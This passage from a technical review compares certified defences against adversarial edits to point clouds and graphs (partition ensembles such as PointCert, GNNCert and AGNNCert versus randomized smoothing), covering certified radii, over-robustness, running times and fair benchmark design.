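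The size of the subsets matters more. In the published test, PointGuard's subsets had 256 points, about ten times as many as PointCert's parts, so each point belonged to 2.56% of the subsets. At that size, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 26 modified points. With any subset size above 137, PointGuard would have scored zero at 50 modified points, however good its base classifier. The zero for Gaussian noise likewise comes from converting a distance into a number of points.

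Smaller subsets have a much higher limit, as Liu and colleagues had already shown with subsets of 16 points from clouds of 2,048. Zhang and colleagues chose subsets of 256 points because this gave PointGuard about the same certified accuracy as PointCert when there was no attack. The two scores have different requirements, which makes the comparison less fair. PointCert only has to return the right label, but PointGuard must also show that the winning label's lower bound is above the runner-up's upper bound, so it fails on close votes.

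With small subsets, PointGuard's certified accuracy without an attack has been much lower than PointCert's. Sampling error probably can't explain a large gap. To certify 50 perturbed points, PointCert needs a lead of at least half the votes, and it had one on 79% of the objects. A lead that large is easy to confirm from 1,000 random subsets, and with subsets of 25 points and exact probabilities, it would let PointGuard certify 114 modified points. If PointGuard does much worse than this, its base classifier is probably less accurate on the subsets, perhaps because it was trained differently.

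### Thirty parts against a thousand noisy graphs

Xia and colleagues compared GNNCert with two methods that flip each possible edge with probability 0.3 and a third that keeps a random tenth of the edges. A unanimous vote gives these radii at their settings:

| Method | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| GNNCert, 30 parts | 15 edges |
| Flipping edges, 1,000 noisy graphs | 9 edges |
| Keeping a tenth of the edges, 1,000 noisy graphs | about 6 edges |

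The three methods compared with GNNCert therefore had to score zero beyond nine edges. With 100,000 noisy graphs, the limit for the flipping methods would have been 21 edges, which is higher than GNNCert's limit.

The flipping noise also makes the graphs very hard to recognise. An average-sized PROTEINS graph keeps about 51 real edges and gains about 200 false ones, while an average-sized DD graph keeps about 500 and gains nearly 12,000. Lai and colleagues, who developed AuditVotes to repair such noisy graphs, report that even a 0.1 chance of adding each absent edge cuts clean accuracy below 50%. They were discussing citation networks, which have far more absent edges than a small molecule, so the damage on MUTAG is probably smaller. One of the two flipping methods was sparsity-aware smoothing, which normally adds few or no false edges.

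A better match for GNNCert would delete each edge with probability 29/30 and add none. Each noisy graph would then have about as many edges as one of GNNCert's 30 parts, and the base classifier should produce similar votes. Suppose the vote is 80% to 20%. In GNNCert this means 24 parts to 6, which certifies 9 edge changes. The radius for smoothing depends on how many noisy graphs it uses:

| Votes | Certified radius, any mix of additions and deletions |
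|---|---|
| GNNCert, 30 parts | 9 edges |
| Smoothing, 30 noisy graphs | none |
| Smoothing, 1,000 noisy graphs | 12 edges |
| Smoothing, exact probabilities | 13 edges |

The two methods would tie at about 150 noisy graphs. Partitioning is therefore the better choice when only a few dozen classifications can be run, while smoothing can do better with more.

Xia and colleagues also reran the competing methods with 30 noisy graphs each, and the certified accuracy of those methods fell sharply. Sampling error makes this drop unavoidable. With 30 graphs and an error probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of only one edge under the flipping noise, and about three edges when the method keeps a tenth of the edges.

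Xia and colleagues also point to the base classifiers. On MUTAG, GNNCert's base classifier was 91.9% accurate, compared with 82.6% for the one given subsampled graphs with a tenth of the edges. GNNCert's parts have even fewer edges, so the amount of structure can't explain its advantage. Training may explain part of the gap, but the test set has only 63 molecules, so chance could also matter.

Lai and colleagues, who designed neither method, compared the two on Cora-ML. Without an attack, sparsity-aware smoothing with a deletion probability of 0.8 and no false edges was 78.1% accurate, and GNNCert with 20 parts was about 70% accurate. GNNCert's certified accuracy was about 65% against seven added or deleted edges. Smoothing's was 65.1% against five deletions and 54.9% against ten, and at this noise level it could not certify more than three added edges. GNNCert therefore gave the stronger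 guarantee, but each of its parts kept 5% of the edges while the noisy graphs kept 20%, so this comparison doesn't match the inputs either.

### Injected nodes

Li and Wang compared AGNNCert with node-aware bi-smoothing for attackers who inject nodes with up to five edges each. For the smoothing method, they tried all nine combinations of node and edge removal rates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and used the best result. When both rates are 0.9, a unanimous vote certifies at most 16 injected nodes.

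AGNNCert's limit depends on the number of parts, which is uncertain. Li and Wang give 30 as the default for labelling nodes and 300 for whole graphs, but their measurements suggest the reverse. Testing AGNNCert took 17 to 33 times as long as testing an ordinary network on whole graphs, and more than 400 times as long on nodes. The limits for injected nodes would be:

| Method | With 30 parts | With 300 parts |
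|---|---|---|
| AGNNCert, edge-centric | 3 nodes | 30 nodes |
| AGNNCert, node-centric | 15 nodes | 150 nodes |

Li and Wang found that the edge-centric version performed about as well as smoothing. This is plausible if its limit was 30 nodes, but hardly plausible if it was 3. The node-centric version's limit would then have been more than nine times smoothing's, so its clear win is unsurprising.

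Smoothing could also have had a much higher limit. If it removed nodes and edges with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, it could certify more than 1,000 injected nodes with five edges each. Almost no edges would remain in the noisy graphs, but partitioning also removes most edges. With 300 parts, a typical paper in Cora-ML has no neighbours in about 98% of the parts. A test at these settings would show which base classifier performs better when it has to rely on a paper's own features.

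AGNNCert's node-centric version would still have the advantage of needing no limit on how many edges an injected node has. Without a limit of five edges, smoothing at a removal rate of 0.99 could certify at most 68 nodes.

### A classifier that ignores the edges

A classifier that uses only node features has an unlimited radius against edge changes, so an edge certificate is useful only where its certified accuracy is higher than that classifier's ordinary accuracy.

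On several of the usual datasets, it is hard for a graph neural network to outperform a model that ignores edges. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019) found that none of the graph neural networks it tested beat a baseline without edges on DD, PROTEINS or ENZYMES. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks with Node Transition Probability-based Message Passing and DropNode* (2020) similarly found that adding a graph layer to a network that ignored edges improved accuracy only marginally on these three datasets, but by six percentage points on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds.

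GNNCert's own results fit this pattern. A classifier that hardly needs the edges loses little accuracy when it receives only a few of them at a time. Dividing the edges lowered clean accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on DD, PROTEINS and ENZYMES, but by up to 15 points on two datasets, one of which was NCI1. Li and Wang's network was 75% accurate on PROTEINS both with and without the division.

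PGNNCert's edge-centric version had 74.4% accuracy on PROTEINS without an attack and 51.8% against five poisoned edges. If a classifier that ignores edges also reaches roughly 75%, as the earlier studies suggest, it keeps that accuracy however many edges are changed. PGNNCert's guarantee would then be weaker against any attack on five or more edges.

The sparsity-aware baseline in AuditVotes is an extreme case. On both Citeseer and Cora-ML, its certified accuracy against 20 added edges was below 15%, the same as its accuracy without an attack. Accuracy didn't fall because the smoothed classifier almost certainly gave nearly every node the same label. The defence would look perfect if judged only by how quickly certified accuracy falls. Lai and colleagues also attacked a version with less noise and note that, even before the attack, it was much less accurate than a network without edges.

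Ignoring the edges doesn't protect a classifier from changes to features, and when the task is to label a whole graph, injected nodes add features of their own. The objection also doesn't apply to point clouds. A point cloud classifier's only input is the points, so it can be immune to changes in them only by returning the same label for every object. PointCert's 79% at 50 perturbed points is therefore better evidence of a useful guarantee than a similar figure for edges on PROTEINS would be.

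### When the right answer changes too

A certified radius can also be too large. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations, or most of a molecule's bonds, the correct label may change, and a classifier that keeps the old label is then wrong. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) calls this **over-robustness**. It compares a classifier with a reference that represents the correct answer. The classifier is over-robust if the two agree on the original graph but some permitted change alters only the reference's label. In an adversarial example, the change alters only the classifier's label.

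Nobody knows the most likely class of each node in a real graph, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes by a known rule that let them calculate it. Each node belongs to one of two classes. Two nodes of the same class are linked with probability 0.63%, and two of different classes with probability 0.15%. The features come from two overlapping bell curves whose centres are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative.

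If a node's features favour neither class, its most likely class is the one more of its neighbours belong to. A typical node of class A might have three neighbours from A and one from B. If an attacker links it to three more nodes from B, the count becomes 3 to 4 and B is more likely. A certificate for three edges would guarantee that the classifier still predicts A.

The middle columns below give the accuracy of the best possible classifier. The last four columns give the share of nodes whose most likely class changes when an attacker links them to nodes in the other class.

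| K | Features only | Features and edges | 1 added edge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 66.6% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

At K = 1, a classifier with a radius of three edges on every node would give the less likely answer for almost half the nodes after this attack. At K = 5, the same radius would nearly always be justified, because the features determine the answer and the edges add very little. Large edge radii are therefore reasonable mainly on data where a classifier that ignores edges would also do well.

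Ordinary graph neural networks were over-robust too. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN at K = 0.5, allowing as many edge changes for each node as it had links and choosing the most similar nodes from the other class. About 30% of the measured robustness was over-robustness, compared with 11% under Nettack, a stronger attack. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, reduced the 30% to 21% without lowering accuracy.

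Gosch and colleagues also tested a GCN on Cora-ML. Under a weak attack, half of its predictions for papers with a single link withstood more than ten edge changes. The researchers suspect that the most robust predictions are over-robust, but they can't confirm it because they had no reference for the right answers. AGNNCert's certified size of 200 on this kind of data is a stronger reason for the same suspicion, since a typical paper has about six links.

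How serious this is depends on what the label means. The reference treats an attacker's links as real evidence about the node, as if they had arisen naturally. That makes sense for a molecule, which becomes a different substance when its bonds change, but less sense for a fraudster, who is still a fraudster after linking to a hundred honest accounts. A bank would want the label to stay the same after all hundred links, so the larger radius would be better in that case.

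In principle, accuracy and the right amount of robustness don't conflict. Gosch and colleagues prove that, for a node newly added to the graph, a classifier can have the best possible accuracy and match the reference under every permitted change. Such a classifier's radius would often be only a few edges at K = 1, and a method that certified a larger radius would have to be less accurate on some of the altered graphs.

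### Errors and running times

Partition ensembles are much faster to certify. The table gives the test times in seconds that Xia and colleagues and Li and Wang report.

| Dataset | Partition ensemble | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GNNCert: 8 | 25 to 48 |
| PROTEINS | GNNCert: 13 | 196 to 788 |
| ENZYMES | GNNCert: 11 | 95 to 2,629 |
| NCI1 | GNNCert: 22 | 525 to 4,488 |
| Cora-ML | AGNNCert, edge-centric: 7 | 1,658 |
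| Amazon-C | AGNNCert, edge-centric: 35 | 15,792 |
| PubMed | AGNNCert, edge-centric: 45 | 60,589 |

Most of the difference in running time comes from the number of votes. When Xia and colleagues gave all four methods 30 graphs on MUTAG, GNNCert took 8 seconds in total and the other three took 8 to 13. Denser noisy graphs also take longer to process. Lai and colleagues needed 9 minutes 33 seconds to test sparsity-aware smoothing on Cora-ML when each absent edge had a 0.2 chance of being added. Repairing each noisy graph reduced this by a minute, because the base classifier then had fewer edges to process.

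Although PointCert splits each object into 400 parts, it takes less than 0.51 seconds per object because the parts are so small. The gap is narrower for training. GNNCert took 773 seconds to train on MUTAG, compared with 1,136 to 1,455 seconds for competing methods. AGNNCert and node-aware bi-smoothing took about the same time per pass through the data.

These times are for complete certificates. Smoothing needs far fewer noisy copies when it only has to return a label or confirm a chosen radius, whereas a partition ensemble gets the label and the radius from the same votes.

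The partition certificates are also deterministic. Li and Wang allowed the smoothing method an error probability of 1% per node. They tested on about 11,800 nodes in PubMed, so up to 118 of its radii could be expected to be wrong. The error probability can be made much smaller while weakening the certificates only slightly. If all 50,000 noisy graphs produce the same label, the lower bound on that label's true share is 99.991% with an error probability of 1% and 99.972% with one in a million. In the earlier point cloud example with 10,000 random subsets, lowering the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 134 modified points to 130.

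With a deterministic certificate, two people who run the same ensemble on the same input get the same radius, and nobody has to trust a random number generator. But removing a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails is seldom a good reason to accept a much smaller radius.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The published tests mostly fix one setting for each method and increase the attack size, which favours whichever method has the higher limit at its chosen setting. It would be better to try many settings, such as 50 to 1,000 parts and subsets of 10 to 256 points, choose each method's best setting for each attack size on validation data, and report certified accuracy on separate test data. This would give one curve per method.

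A fair comparison would use the same network for both methods, trained equally carefully on the kind of input it votes on. Giving each vote the same amount of evidence would then separate the effect of the proof from that of the base classifier. For example, if parts and random subsets of 25 points produced very different vote shares, the cause would have to be the training or the uneven sizes of the parts.

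The test also needs to give both methods the same number of classifications per input, because partitioning does better with 30 and smoothing may do better with 10,000. Reporting the radius at several such numbers would let readers choose a method to suit the time they have. Accuracy without an attack should count the labels each system returns, with abstentions listed separately, so that a close vote doesn't count as correct for one method and wrong for the other.

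For graphs, each plot should include a horizontal line showing the accuracy of a classifier that ignores edges. The certificates being compared must also cover the same attack. Deleting five edges, adding or deleting five edges, and adding one account with five edges are different attacks, even though each involves five edges.

Dataset names also need checking, because two different datasets are called MUTAG. Xia and colleagues use one with 188 molecules, and Li and Wang use one with 4,337. Comparing GNNCert's certified accuracy of 92% on the first with AGNNCert's clean accuracy of 66% on the second therefore doesn't show which method is better.
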